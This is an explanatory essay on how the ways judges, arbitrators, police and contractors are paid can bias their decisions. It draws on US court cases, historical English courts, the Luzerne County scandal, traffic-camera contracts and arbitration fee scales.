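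The judges of the New Orleans criminal court controlled a fund that allotted each of them $250,000 a year for staff salaries. About a quarter of the fund's income came from the court's fines and fees. When collections fell, the court sometimes cut services, reduced staff pay and left jobs unfilled, and the judges tried to collect more. Six people who owed between $148 and $901.50 had each spent between six days and two weeks in jail for not paying. The Fifth Circuit held in *Cain v. White* (2019) that these judges could not neutrally decide whether someone could afford to pay a debt to the judges' own fund. It added that it was not suggesting that any judge had given in to the temptation.

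Six days later the same appeals court decided *Caliste*, on bail. When a defendant bought a commercial bond, 1.8% of its value went into the same fund, so bail of $5,000 brought in $90 and bail of $20,000 would have brought in $360. The court therefore gained more when the magistrate set higher bail, even though bail is not a penalty. Bond fees covered another 20% to 25% of the fund's spending, so the court's decisions financed nearly half of that spending. The sheriff, the district attorney and the public defender's office each received 0.4% of the bond's value.

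The magistrate, Cantrell, had only one vote in 13 on how to spend the fund, which is less influence than Xenia's mayor had with one in five. The Fifth Circuit nevertheless compared him to Monroeville's mayor, because he needed clerks and court reporters to do his job and the bond fees helped pay for them. It contrasted him with federal judges, who impose fines but don't decide how to spend the money and see no noticeable effect on their own chambers.

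| Case | Share of the budget from penalties or bail | Decision-maker's control of the money | Unconstitutional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dugan* | Not stated | One vote in five | No |
| *Ward* | 37–51% | Chief executive of the village | Yes |
| *Marshall* | Under 1% | None: the national office allocated it | No |
| *Cain* | About 25% | Shared with the other judges | Yes |
| *Caliste* | 20–25% | One vote in 13 | Yes |

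In every arrangement that failed, the money made up a large part of a budget that the judge had to balance. The number of votes doesn't explain these results.

A single penalty can also be large enough to change an agency's finances. Puerto Rico's Environmental Quality Board sought to fine the oil company Esso $76 million over a fuel leak at a service station. *Landmark local environmental penalty claim In jeopardy* (2005), a law firm newsletter article, put the proposed fine at twice the board's operating budget and 5,000 times its previous largest fine under its tank rules, which implies a previous record of about $15,000.

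The federal appeals court for the First Circuit declined to intervene in 2004, before the board had imposed the fine, even though the appeals court saw an "overwhelming appearance of bias", according to the trial judge in *Esso Standard Oil Co. v. Freytes*. In *Esso Standard Oil Co. v. Lopez-Freytes* (2008), the appeals court upheld a permanent order blocking the fine and rejected the officials' argument that the lower court was wrong about bias. An agency that kept only a twentieth of a fine that size would increase its budget by a tenth.

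### Elections, future work and the judge's own lawsuit

An adjudicator may also owe their position to someone with a stake in the case. A West Virginia jury awarded $50 million against the Massey coal company. Before the appeal reached the state's highest court, Massey's chairman, Don Blankenship, spent about $3 million to help a lawyer named Brent Benjamin win a seat on it, more than all of Benjamin's other supporters combined. Benjamin refused three times to step aside from the case and twice joined a 3–2 majority that overturned the award.

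The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the new justice should have stepped aside. It considered how large the contributions were compared with other spending, their apparent effect on the election, and their timing, since it was foreseeable that the case would come before him. It did not decide whether he was actually biased. Chief Justice Roberts objected in dissent that a "probability" of bias was too vague a standard. In this case the money came from the side that stood to pay, so the temptation was towards leniency. Whether an election or reappointment biases an adjudicator towards harshness depends on who has influence over it.

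The Fifth Circuit has been less receptive to a claim about a contractor's campaign contributions to a judge, and a panel of the court upheld its dismissal. In a petition filed in June 2025, the Institute for Justice (2025), a public-interest law firm, described a New Orleans judge who made people awaiting trial sign contracts with a company called ETOH, which had contributed to his campaign. According to the petition, he then threatened them with jail or longer ankle monitoring when the company wanted to be paid. The Institute for Justice argued that the panel had looked only at the contributions and ignored how the whole arrangement worked. This is one side's account, but the objection matters to anyone tracing money, because a contribution that looks harmless alone may be part of a longer exchange.

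The prospect of future cases can create the same pressure. In *Brown v. Vance* (1981), the Fifth Circuit struck down Mississippi's fee per case because it tempted justices of the peace to favor the creditors and arresting officers who brought the cases. Finding this incentive requires knowing who chooses where to file, as well as the fee schedule.

*Lavoie* shows how an adjudicator can gain from a penalty without receiving any of it. The case began when an insurer refused in bad faith to pay some of a woman's medical expenses. Cohen's *Aetna Life Insurance Company v. Lavoie* reports that a jury awarded $3.5 million in punitive damages and Alabama's highest court upheld the award by five votes to four, with Justice Embry casting the deciding vote. Embry was the lead plaintiff in a nearly identical lawsuit in a lower court. He had no share in the $3.5 million, but a precedent in favor of large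 awards made his own claim more valuable.

The U.S. Supreme Court held that he should not have taken part. It did not disqualify his colleagues. They might conceivably have gained a little as members of a class action against their own insurers, but the Court considered that interest too remote.

### How to break the link

The usual remedy is to pay penalties into a general fund and pay adjudicators a salary that doesn't depend on how they rule. Who manages the fund matters more than what it is called. Monroeville's fines went into the village's general treasury, and the arrangement still failed because the judge was responsible for that treasury. It is usually better to send fines to a state treasury, since one court's fines make little difference to it and the judge doesn't have to balance its budget.

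In *Caliste*, the Fifth Circuit noted that New Orleans could end the magistrate's role in managing the fund, but it suspected that only cutting the link between the court's revenue and the fund would remove the temptation. WWNO, a New Orleans public radio station, reported that Louisiana later passed a law meant to fix the conflict. In 2024, Type Investigations found that judges elsewhere in the state still controlled similar funds.

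A revenue cap limits the share of a town's income that may come from fines and sends any excess elsewhere. Under a cap of 20%, Monroeville could have kept about $5,700 of the $23,590 its court brought in during 1964. At that year's rate, the court would have reached the cap by the end of March. Later convictions would have added nothing to the village's budget, but until then the mayor would have had the same incentive as without a cap. A cap also doesn't affect a personal fee such as Pugh's.

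Litigation can force a town to change, but it may take years. The Institute for Justice sued Pagedale, Missouri, in 2015 for using minor property-code violations to raise revenue. The resulting consent decree, a court-enforced settlement, required the town to change its laws and court practices. A federal judge has ended the decree, about a decade after the suit began (Institute for Justice, 2026).

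Replacing the judge works when only one person has a stake, as with Benjamin and Embry. In New Orleans, all 13 judges administered the fund, so a replacement from the same court would have had the same interest. In *Ward*, the village argued that an Ohio statute already let defendants ask to remove a biased mayor. The U.S. Supreme Court doubted that the statute covered a challenge to the whole system. The Court also thought that if the statute required each defendant to prove special prejudice in his own case, it asked too much of defendants and didn't protect them enough.

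The village also argued that a defendant could get a new trial in a county court. The Court rejected this argument because nothing suggested that the chance of reversal would weaken the mayor's incentive to convict, and because the defendant was entitled to a neutral judge "in the first instance". The incentive survives because few defendants are likely to pay for a second trial over a $50 fine. If the county court overturned one conviction in 20, the village would still keep most of the money. The Court left open whether a mayor could accept a voluntary guilty plea.

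This is hard to reconcile with *Marshall*, where the right to a fresh hearing helped to save the scheme. In both cases, an official with an institutional interest set a penalty and someone independent could reconsider it. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished the cases by the official's role. Monroeville's mayor had already held a trial and convicted the defendant, whereas the labor official's assessment became a complaint that he had to prove if the employer objected. The distinction does little for an employer who misses the 15-day deadline to object, because the penalty set by the accuser then becomes final.

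### What the legal test leaves out

The test is whether an arrangement creates a possible temptation, regardless of how many people a judge wrongly convicted or how much he overcharged the guilty. Defendants therefore don't have to prove what was in a judge's mind. In *Caperton*, the U.S. Supreme Court pointed out that judges can misread their own motives and that outsiders can't easily check them.

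Courts consider the size of the stake, but the same stake can affect two judges very differently. If Pugh had put the cost of either kind of mistake at $1,000, his $12 fee would have lowered his evidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.494, which probably wouldn't have changed any verdicts. If he had put it at $20, the threshold would have fallen to 0.2. The fee is unconstitutional in both cases. A stake that a court considers remote could also influence a judge who doesn't much mind being wrong.

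To find out how many people Pugh convicted for the sake of the fee or the village's budget, researchers would have to compare his verdicts with those that a judge with no financial stake reached in similar cases. The Court could reverse Tumey's conviction without that comparison, but a legislature would need it to decide how much to spend on replacing such fees.

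## How large the bias has proved in courts and enforcement

A good test of whether pay biases judges would compare similar cases decided by judges who gain by convicting and judges who don't, but few studies come close. The best of them covers English civil judges around 1800 and finds a modest shift in who won, which could have other causes. The evidence that money influences police is stronger, but police accuse people and don't decide their cases. None of these studies measures how much larger penalties become when the judge personally keeps a share.

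### Conviction rates before justices of the peace

Lawyers used to joke that "J.P." stood for "judgment for the plaintiff", and critics of fee-paid justices of the peace often pointed out that they rarely acquitted anyone. But even a 95% conviction rate is little evidence of bias unless it can be compared with the rate in courts whose judges earn nothing by convicting.

A survey that found a 95% conviction rate before fee-paid justices would be compatible with the fees having had no effect, because salaried justices can convict just as often. The Texas Attorney General once concluded that it was unconstitutional for justices in Johnson County to collect $4 for each conviction, and since 1973 Texas has required its counties to pay justices of the peace a salary. Yet in 2001 the justices convicted in 98.2% of the criminal trials they decided without a jury, according to Texas Courts' *caseload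 trends*. In Utah, Salt Lake City Weekly's *Nickled & Dimed by Utah's Justice Courts* reported that of 2,411 traffic charges that went to trial before a judge in 2009, only 154 ended in a not guilty verdict. Court officials said this was not unusual for minor offences.

Judges can convict more often than juries even without a conviction fee. In Texas, where judges had no such fee, juries convicted in 90.1% of trials in 2001, about eight points less often than judges. By 2003 the gap had grown to about 13 points, according to Texas Courts. Defendants with stronger cases may be more likely to ask for a jury, or jurors may simply be more lenient. So although jurors in a fee-paid court never received the judge's fee, a researcher who found a 10-point gap there couldn't attribute it to the fee.

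It can also be hard to tell which justices had a conviction fee. The defendant in *People v. Cheever* (1963) challenged Michigan's practice of paying justices for each official act. The schedule allowed 60 cents for committing someone to jail and another 60 cents for filing a certificate of conviction. An acquittal requires neither, so paperwork fees can work as a small conviction fee.

Mississippi provides better evidence because some of its judges competed directly for cases. The flat fee that Judge Wisdom considered in *Brown v. Vance* was $6 per criminal case. Some judges received many more cases than others. The plaintiffs argued that this was because police preferred judges who were likely to convict, but the trial court attributed it to differences in roads, traffic and accidents between districts.

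That explanation fails in Hinds and DeSoto counties, where two judges shared each district, and therefore the same roads, but had widely different caseloads. In Jackson, the two judges' offices were only a few blocks apart, and one judge, a well-qualified lawyer, resigned because he couldn't attract enough cases. The highway patrol told its officers to divide tickets evenly, but its chief acknowledged that some favored particular judges. Wisdom inferred that officers chose the judge they thought most likely to convict.

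Mississippi's flat fee may have rewarded judges for convicting, but the caseloads don't show whether any judge convicted more people to earn it, because a judge who was harsh by temperament would have attracted just as many cases.

### English judges who lived partly on litigants' fees

England's royal courts offer a clearer test, because Parliament changed the judges' pay on a known date. The judges of the King's Bench, Common Pleas and Exchequer earned fees from litigants on top of their salaries. By 1600 a plaintiff could bring almost any contract or injury claim in any of the three courts. Klerman (2007) argues in *Jurisdictional Competition and the Evolution of the Common Law* that the judges competed for plaintiffs by making the law more favorable to them. As in Mississippi, the fee for a case didn't depend on who won it, so judges gained from favoring plaintiffs by attracting future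 cases.

For example, a debtor who repaid a written loan but forgot to get a receipt could lose in Common Pleas and have to pay again. He could then ask Chancery, a separate court, to order the creditor to stop. Because Chancery earned fees from cases brought by defendants in the other courts, it had a reason to protect those defendants. It developed many of the defenses that contract law still recognizes, including mistake. Klerman acknowledges another possible explanation, that these defenses required careful fact-finding better suited to Chancery's professional judges than to lay juries.

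In 1799 Parliament took fees away from all the Exchequer judges and from every judge of the other two courts except the chief justices, who kept theirs until 1825. It raised the affected judges' salaries by more than they lost in fees, but they no longer earned more by hearing more cases. Parliament acted out of general dissatisfaction with fees, not because of how the judges were deciding cases, so comparing the years before and after is more informative.

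Klerman first compared reported cases from 1798 and 1800. Plaintiffs' win rate fell from 56% to 40% in King's Bench but rose from 54% to 60% in Common Pleas. Across both courts it fell from 55% to 50%, a change small enough to be chance. This test is weak because litigants adapt. If judges become less generous to plaintiffs, those with doubtful claims will settle or give up, and the rest may win about as often as before.

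He then turned to leading cases, which set precedents on new questions and are less likely to settle out of court. He took them from two histories of English law and a casebook on injury law. Plaintiffs won 69% of the 302 leading cases from 1600 to 1798 and 57% of the 203 from 1800 to 1872. This fall of 12 percentage points is statistically significant and is the best available estimate of the effect of removing the fees. It measures who won, the civil counterpart of finding fault, and not how much the loser had to pay.

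However, the timing complicates this explanation. The next table divides the same cases more finely. Its first row is calculated from Klerman's figures for shorter periods.

| Period | Leading cases | Won by plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|
| 1600–1774 | 252 | 72% |
| 1775–1798 | 50 | 54% |
| 1800–1824 | 57 | 56% |
| 1826–1872 | 143 | 57% |

Most of the fall came in the quarter-century before the judges lost their fees. Klerman attributes the low figure for 1775–1798 largely to nine King's Bench cases from the early 1790s, which all favored defendants and all came from a single history. Without them, that figure would be about 66%, and there would again be a fall of 10 points in 1800. But with so few cases, a fall of that size could easily be due to chance, and it is risky to drop cases because they don't fit.

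The 1825 reform had no visible effect, even though fees had made up about 37% of the chief justices' official income in 1797. For the judges who lost their fees in 1799, the share had been only 8% to 19%. Klerman attributes the lack of effect to the chief justice being only one of four judges who decided these cases together. That is plausible, but it makes the 1825 reform weak evidence either for or against the view that fees bias judges.

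Other causes may also have made the law less favorable to plaintiffs. After the reforms, English judges made it nearly impossible for workers to sue an employer over a colleague's negligence and barred most consumers from suing a manufacturer. Klerman counts these decisions as consistent with his theory, but they came in 1837 and 1842, and judges who sympathized with employers and manufacturers might have reached them however they were paid. He argues that class bias can't explain the broad shift around 1799, though the table leaves some doubt about whether the shift happened then.

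Even a clear fall in plaintiffs' victories wouldn't prove that the earlier judges were biased, because the figures don't show which plaintiffs deserved to win. *Rivalry and superior dispatch*, an article on the same English courts, notes that Adam Smith praised the rivalry between them. If competition made it quicker and cheaper to collect genuine debts, plaintiffs would have won more often because more people with good claims could enforce them.

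Salaried judges can still have reasons to attract cases. Klerman and Reilly point out in *Forum Selling* that some judges want more cases for prestige, to benefit the local economy or to help win re-election. A comparison of the years before and after 1799 can therefore measure only the part of the temptation that came from fees.

### The Luzerne County judges

In a much more recent case involving far larger sums, two judges in Luzerne County, Pennsylvania, took money from the builder and a co-owner of private detention centers. One judge, Mark Ciavarella, was sending children to those centers at the time. The other, Michael Conahan, was the county's president judge and controlled the court's budget. A state inquiry, the Interbranch Commission on Juvenile Justice (2010), examined how the court had failed.

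In January 2002 Conahan signed an agreement for the court to pay the first center $1,314,000 a year. He later removed the funding for the county's own center, which effectively closed it. Federal prosecutors alleged that the two judges received more than $2.8 million, including $997,600 in connection with building the first center and $1 million when a second opened in 2005. Ciavarella admitted taking money but called it a "finder's fee" and denied that he had traded children's freedom for it. Conahan agreed in 2010 to plead guilty to racketeering. A jury convicted Ciavarella on 12 counts in 2011 and acquitted him on 27.

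The main payments followed the construction and expansion of the centers, although the press's name for the scandal, "kids for cash", suggests a payment for each child. The court owed the same annual rent however many children it sent, so the judges' incentive to fill the beds was less direct. The owners depended on county contracts, including one in 2004 worth about $58 million, and an empty building would have made those contracts harder to defend. One probation officer testified that when the first center opened, his superior told him to "just fill the beds".

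Ciavarella placed 330 children in institutions in 2003, which the commission put at twice the statewide average, and 219 in 2007, which was two and a half times the average. In 2009, another judge had placed only 65 by October.

But Ciavarella's placement rate had exceeded the state average every year since 1999, before the first center opened in 2003 and before 2000, when prosecutors said the judges' dealings with its owner began. He also sent children to many institutions that had no connection with the payments. He was known for zero tolerance and warned pupils at school assemblies that he would send them away. In 2002, about 55% of the children in his court gave up their right to a lawyer, compared with 7% across the state. After he left, every child had a lawyer, so the fall in placements reflects that change, and probably public scrutiny, as well as the end of the payments.

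The rise from twice the state average to two and a half times is consistent with the money having made a harsh judge harsher. But it could have many other causes, and one judge's record isn't enough to tell them apart.

Much of the harm came from how severe the penalties were. One young woman testified that at 16, with no previous arrests, she had spent eight months in two institutions for making a rude gesture at a police officer. Arthur Grim, the judge who reviewed the cases for Pennsylvania's Supreme Court, concluded that with a competent lawyer and an impartial judge, most of the minor cases would have ended in a consent decree or some lesser sanction.

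The Pennsylvania Supreme Court threw out all of the roughly 4,000 juvenile cases that Ciavarella decided from January 2003 to May 2008. The court could no longer trust any of those decisions, but the figure is not an estimate of how many the money changed. Some of the children had committed serious assaults, and their victims objected when the findings were thrown out.

### Police and city budgets

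Researchers know more about police because they can compare thousands of stops and arrests across places with different finances. The results are only indirect evidence about adjudicators, and the money usually goes to the department or town rather than the officer.

Many American police departments may keep part of the property they seize in drug cases. Baicker and Jacobson (2007), in *Finders Keepers*, found that local governments offset this income by cutting police budgets, and that police responded to what remained after those cuts, not to the share set by statute. A department that may keep 80% of what it seizes has little reason to seize more if the county then cuts its budget by the amount it keeps. Comparisons between places are hard to interpret, mainly because those with a larger drug trade will have more arrests and more to seize, whatever the rules.

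*Political Economy at Any Speed* (Makowsky and Stratmann 2009) comes closer to an adjudicator's work because it covers both whether to penalize someone and how heavily. It examines speeding stops in Massachusetts, where officers could give a warning or a fine and had some discretion over the amount. Officers were more likely to fine drivers from out of town, and gave them larger fines. Fines were also more likely in towns where voters had refused to raise property taxes beyond the legal limit. Money may not be the only motive, since drivers from elsewhere can't vote in local elections and are less likely to return to contest a ticket.

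In *Red Ink in the Rearview Mirror*, Garrett and Wagner (2009) followed North Carolina counties from 1990 to 2003. Police issued more tickets in the year after a county's revenue fell, but they didn't issue fewer after it rose. If the increase came only from a weak economy changing how people drive or how police spend their time, tickets should have fallen again in good years.

This evidence doesn't establish that police ticketed innocent drivers. Most of the extra tickets from towns short of money may have gone to people who really were speeding and would otherwise have received a warning. In a later paper, *More Tickets, Fewer Accidents* (2011), Makowsky and Stratmann found that these extra tickets reduced road accidents. Enforcing traffic law for revenue can thus make roads safer, but it is much harder to claim a similar benefit when a judge convicts on weak evidence.

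The U.S. Justice Department's 2015 report on Ferguson, Missouri, connects a judge's reappointment to the city's budget. Ferguson's court brought in about $1.4 million in fines and fees in the 2010 fiscal year, and the city expected more than twice as much in 2015, nearly a quarter of its general revenue. In 2012 a council member opposed reappointing the municipal judge, complaining that he didn't listen to testimony. The city manager replied that the city could not afford any decrease in its fines, and the judge kept his job.

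The exchange is unusually direct evidence that officials valued a judge for the money his court raised. It isn't evidence of how he would have ruled in a city that didn't need the money. Investigators also chose Ferguson because they already suspected its police, so its figures don't measure how common the problem is.

### Traffic cameras and payment per ticket

Red-light cameras were an early form of automated detection, and some cities paid the companies that ran them for each ticket. San Diego's contractor, Lockheed Martin IMS, received $70 per paid ticket. Drivers alleged that this gave the company a reason to put cameras where they would catch the most people and to accept doubtful photographs.

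In 2001 a California judge, Ronald Styn, excluded the camera evidence in about 290 San Diego cases. State law required a government agency to operate the cameras, and he found that the city had left too much of the work to a company that was paid per ticket. He also thought that paying the company this way undermined trust in the evidence. The case established that the company had a financial interest in the tickets and too little supervision, but not that it had invented violations. The size of the bias can't be estimated from the case, because there was no comparison with a contractor on a fixed fee.

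The company was closer to an accuser than an adjudicator, because a driver could still contest the ticket in court. But many drivers pay without contesting the ticket, and then nobody outside the ticketing process checks the photograph.

Since 2004, California has banned new contracts that pay camera suppliers according to the number of tickets or a percentage of the revenue. Washington and Colorado similarly require a supplier's pay to reflect the value of its equipment and services.

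A fixed fee can still depend on tickets if the contract limits what the city must pay. Some California cities agreed to a monthly fee with a "cost neutrality" clause, so they never owed the supplier more than the cameras brought in. Suppose the fee is $6,000 a month for each camera and the city receives $150 from each ticket. Each of the first 40 tickets then earns the supplier $150, more than twice what San Diego paid per ticket. Further tickets that month earn it nothing, so the supplier's incentive to issue more tickets is strongest at the intersections where drivers break the law least.

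## Choose between a salary, a flat fee, hourly pay and a fee set by the claim

An adjudicator whose pay doesn't depend on the penalty still has financial incentives. A salaried judge can do little work without losing pay. A flat fee rewards rushing, hourly pay rewards taking longer, and a fee based on the size of the claim rewards attracting large claims. These are drawbacks, but none of the four pays the adjudicator more for choosing a larger penalty.

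Switching need not cost more. In the earlier example of 100 accused people, an unbiased adjudicator imposed 16 fines of $10,000 each. An 8% share of those fines comes to $12,800, or $128 per case. The table compares that share with four other ways of paying $12,800. It also shows what the adjudicator would earn under each if they fined the 32 people against whom the evidence was mixed.

| Form of pay | Pay for 16 fines | Pay for 48 fines | How to earn more |
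|---|---|---|---|
| 8% of each fine imposed | $12,800 | $38,400 | Impose more fines or larger ones |
| Flat fee of $128 per case | $12,800 | $12,800 | Hear more cases |
| $128 an hour, at one hour per case | $12,800 | $12,800 | Take longer |
| 1.28% of the fine the accuser asks for | $12,800 | $12,800 | Attract larger claims |
| Salary of $12,800 | $12,800 | $12,800 | Negotiate a raise |

The 8% share costs the same as the flat fee only if it doesn't change the adjudicator's behavior. If it does, it costs three times as much, and most of the extra money rewards the adjudicator for fining innocent people. One practical advantage of the share is that the fines cover it, while a town that offers $128 per case has to find the money even in a year when nobody is fined.

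### Salaries, and why American officials once lived on fees

A salaried judge who hears 50 cases earns as much as a colleague who hears 100. Courts usually guard against idleness with deadlines, published figures on how long each judge takes, and a presiding judge who can redistribute cases. When a judge is idle, an accused person may wait months for a hearing, and a judge who only skims the file will make mistakes. But a salary gives a lazy judge no financial reason to make mistakes that favor one side.

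American governments kept paying officials by fee partly because of the opposite worry, that officials without a profit motive would do too little. Ariens explains that Parrillo's history divides these fees into facilitative payments and bounties. A facilitative payment came from someone who wanted a service, such as a land title, and gave the official a reason to provide it. A bounty rewarded an official for enforcing the law against someone who did not want it enforced.

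A serious argument for bounties, according to the Cato Institute's review of the book, was that they gave officials a reason to do "disagreeable, unpopular work". The review cites the congressman Thomas B. Reed, who in 1887 contrasted crimes against a community, such as murder, with crimes against the United States. Everyone is on the alert for a murderer, but people may care much less about catching a neighbor who has broken a federal law.

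Bounties often made officials too zealous, and *Against the Profit Motive* has a chapter on prosecutors titled "cash for convictions". An official who lives on applicants' fees has a reason to approve their applications. Another chapter describes salaries as a reaction against this kind of "customer service" and a way to get a government that could say no.

Legislatures tried to regulate fees before they abolished them. In an interview for BackStory's *A Century of Reform*, Parrillo said that regulating them became logistically impossible, and that officers often ignored the legislature and kept striking individual deals. People now called those deals corrupt because they had come to believe that the legislature should set the terms. Parrillo cautions that an apparent rise in corruption during this period was often the same behavior judged by a new standard.

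Bounties are much harder to justify for judges than for the officials who investigate offences. Someone else brings cases to a judge, so the judge doesn't have to seek out unpopular ones.

### Flat fees and hourly pay

Suppose a careful hearing takes two hours and a hasty one takes an hour. At a flat fee of $128 per case, the careful adjudicator earns $64 an hour and the hasty one earns $128. An adjudicator can also earn more by attracting cases, as Mississippi's justices of the peace could when police chose which judge to use. Having someone else assign the cases removes most of the incentive to attract them, but preventing haste requires checking the work.

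Haste can also bias the verdict if one verdict takes less work than the other. If a finding of fault leads to a second hearing on severity, an adjudicator on a flat fee can finish sooner by acquitting. A court might respond by paying separately for the second hearing, but the adjudicator would receive that payment only after finding fault, so anything beyond the value of the extra work would be a conviction fee.

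Flat fees work best for short tasks of predictable length. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which administers commercial arbitrations, uses one for emergency arbitrators, who rule on requests that can't wait for a full tribunal. The ICC sets $37,500 for the arbitrator's fees and expenses, which the applicant pays before the ICC appoints anyone (ICC, 2026). The arbitrator normally has to issue an order within 15 days of receiving the file. If the case needs more work than expected, the president of the ICC Court, which supervises the arbitrations but doesn't decide them, can increase the fee.

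ICC also combines a flat fee with pay for time. According to its *Arbitration and ADR*, ICC pays €4,000 for a "Quick Look Review" by experts, however many take part, and pays for any later work based on the time it reasonably takes.

Hourly pay suits cases whose length is hard to predict. ICSID, the World Bank's center for disputes between foreign investors and governments, pays its arbitrators $500 an hour for work on a case and $250 an hour for travel, according to Aceris Law's *ICSID Arbitration Costs* (2025). But an arbitrator who allows five unnecessary eight-hour days of hearings earns another $20,000.

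The Hong Kong International Arbitration Centre caps arbitrators' hourly rates at HK$6,500, about US$833. About a third of the rates are exactly at the cap, according to Mondaq's *HKIAC publishes significant report on arbitrator hourly rates*. A cap limits how much an arbitrator can charge per hour but not how many hours they can bill. Limiting the hours requires a budget for the whole case, a deadline or someone who examines the time sheets.

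Hourly pay can also give an adjudicator a stake in finding fault. Suppose a tribunal first decides whether a company broke a contract, then spends another 150 hours working out the damages only if it finds a breach. At $500 an hour, finding against the company brings an arbitrator $75,000 more in fees. A busy arbitrator would have spent those hours on other paid work and so gains little, but one with no other work may gain nearly the full $75,000. Hearing both questions together reduces this incentive, but the time spent on damages is wasted if the tribunal finds no breach.

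### Fees based on the amount in dispute

Many arbitrators receive a fee that rises with the amount the parties claim. Unlike a share of the penalty, this fee doesn't depend on the amount awarded, because the amount claimed is normally fixed before the decision. An arbitrator who hears a $10 million claim can't increase the fee by awarding $10 million instead of $2 million.

ICC's scale works like income tax bands, with a minimum and a maximum rate for each successive part of the claim. For a single arbitrator hearing a $10 million claim under the ordinary procedure, the scale that took effect on June 1, 2026 gives the following range.

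| Part of the claim | Minimum fee | Maximum fee |
|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | $14,627 | $64,130 |
| $1 million to $2 million | $6,890 | $36,040 |
| $2 million to $5 million | $11,250 | $41,730 |
| $5 million to $10 million | $6,400 | $45,500 |
| Total | $39,167 | $187,400 |

The midpoint is about $113,300. If ICC chose that figure, the arbitrator would earn it whether the claimant won everything, won $2 million or lost. A fee set as a share of the award would need to be about 1.13% to pay the same amount when the claimant won everything. At that rate, the arbitrator would earn about $22,700 if the claimant won $2 million, and nothing if the claimant lost.

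ICC often sets the fee above or below the midpoint, according to its *Costs calculator*. The range is nearly $150,000 wide, so ICC's choice within it affects the arbitrator's pay more than a modest change in the claim would. ICC considers the arbitrator's diligence and efficiency, the time spent, the complexity of the dispute, and the quality and punctuality of the draft award. The list does not include who won, although ICC may consider "any relevant circumstances". ICC also considers whether the case ended before a final award, so an arbitrator may earn less if the parties settle early.

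The fee also rewards large claims, but the falling rates weaken this incentive. The midpoint for a $20 million claim is only about $15,250 higher than for a $10 million claim, and a $100 million claim pays less than twice as much as a $10 million one. The German Arbitration Institute (DIS) likewise uses graduated percentages for disputes between €100,000 and €100 million, and lump sums for smaller ones, according to its *Increase in Arbitrators' Fees for Arbitration Proceedings* (2026).

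Claimants also have a reason not to exaggerate, because ICC collects an advance to cover the fees and its own expenses. Raising a claim from $10 million to $20 million would add $15,250 to the arbitrator's fee and $25,000 to ICC's administrative charge. The tribunal will generally hear only claims for which ICC has received the full advance. The advance also means that the arbitrator, unlike the mayor in *Tumey*, doesn't depend on the losing side to pay.

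The amount in dispute can change during a case, however, and ICC's *2026 Arbitration Rules* (2026) allow ICC to adjust the advance when it does. HSF Kramer's *ICC Arbitration Rules 2026* explains that, after the first case-management conference, the tribunal decides whether to admit new claims. An arbitrator who admits a late $10 million claim may therefore increase the amount on which their own fee is based. Calculating the fee from the claims as they stood at that conference would remove this incentive to admit new ones, but the arbitrator would then do the extra work unpaid. A compromise would be to let ICC pay for the extra hours without moving the case up the fee scale.

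These safeguards would be weaker if accusers could demand more without paying more. If a public prosecutor paid no more to demand a $1 million fine than a $10,000 one, a fee based on the demand would give adjudicators a reason to welcome inflated charges. They still wouldn't earn more by convicting, but they might hear cases with inflated charges sooner.

### Rules against contingent fees

A contingent fee depends on the result. The California Code of Regulations (1997) bars the mediators and arbitrators it covers in state agencies' disputes from charging contingent fees or basing their fees on the outcome. The ban covers both a percentage of the award and a fixed bonus for finding fault. Under California Rules of Court's *Rule 3.859. Compensation and gifts* (2026), a mediator's fee also must not depend on the outcome, even though a mediator only helps the parties reach an agreement and can't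 impose one.

The ICC reaches a similar result by letting only the ICC Court set the fee. The parties and the arbitrator may not make a separate arrangement, which rules out even a bonus that both sides accept. If the parties agreed to pay the arbitrator 1% of any award, the arbitrator would earn more by awarding the claimant more, and the respondent might have consented only because refusing looked like a lack of confidence in its case.

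Neither kind of rule can stop an arbitrator from hoping that the winner will hire them again.

### When one side can choose the arbitrator again

Suppose an arbitrator earns a fixed $10,000 per case and thinks that ruling for an employer raises the chance of another case from that employer by five percentage points. Ruling for the employer is then worth an extra $500 to the arbitrator. If the arbitrator puts the cost of either mistake at $1,000, as in the 100 cases, they need to be 75% sure that the employer was at fault before ruling against it, instead of 50%. The fee for the current case is the same either way, so someone reviewing the fee agreement would find nothing wrong.

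Employment arbitration is a natural place to look for this bias, because an employer may have many disputes while most employees have only one. Amsler (1997), in *Employment Arbitration*, examined 270 commercial and employment awards from 1993 and 1994. Her research from this period, published under the name Lisa Bingham, found some evidence that employers with more than one case did better. Critics replied that this doesn't establish that arbitrators were seeking future business.

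Colvin could test this more directly in *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* because a California law required arbitration providers to publish the employer's and arbitrator's names in each case. He examined 1,213 American Arbitration Association awards from 2003 to 2007, all under procedures that employers had written. Employees won 31.6% of cases against employers that appeared once and 16.9% against employers that appeared more than once.

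Several things other than arbitrator bias could explain that gap. Large employers can afford better lawyers and learn how arbitration works. They may also treat employees more fairly, or settle the strongest complaints internally before they reach an arbitrator. These advantages would help a repeat employer whoever heard the case, so Colvin looked only at repeat employers and compared their results by arbitrator. Employees won 12.0% of cases when the arbitrator heard more than one case involving the same employer, and 18.6% when the arbitrator heard only one.

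Sherwyn, Estreicher and Heise had objected to counting the first case between an employer and an arbitrator as a repeat pairing, since an arbitrator can't return a favor before receiving one. Colvin thought an arbitrator might use that first case to signal a willingness to favor the employer, but he also tested the narrower definition. When he counted only second and later cases as repeat pairings, employees won 11.4% of them and 17.9% of the remaining cases against repeat employers. The gap is almost the same size as when first cases are included, but it is weaker statistical evidence because it rests on only 123 repeat cases.

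Employees also received less on average in repeat pairings, as Colvin defined them, than in other cases against repeat employers ($7,451 compared with $19,146, counting losses as zero). This difference was not statistically significant, and a few large awards can change such averages a good deal.

If the pairing effect is real, arbitrators may have changed their decisions to win more work, or experienced employers may have learned which arbitrators were already inclined to favor them. Colvin's data can't separate these explanations. He also notes that the effect could be larger than it looks, because experienced lawyers for employees sometimes agree to reuse an arbitrator both sides trust, and those cases would raise employees' win rate in the repeat pairings.

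Evidence from another industry supports the explanation that firms choose arbitrators better than consumers do. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) covers two decades of disputes between consumers and securities firms. Both sides received the same randomly generated list of arbitrators, so the researchers could compare those chosen with those who could have been chosen. The evidence suggests that firms know more about the arbitrators than consumers do, which leads to results that favor the industry.

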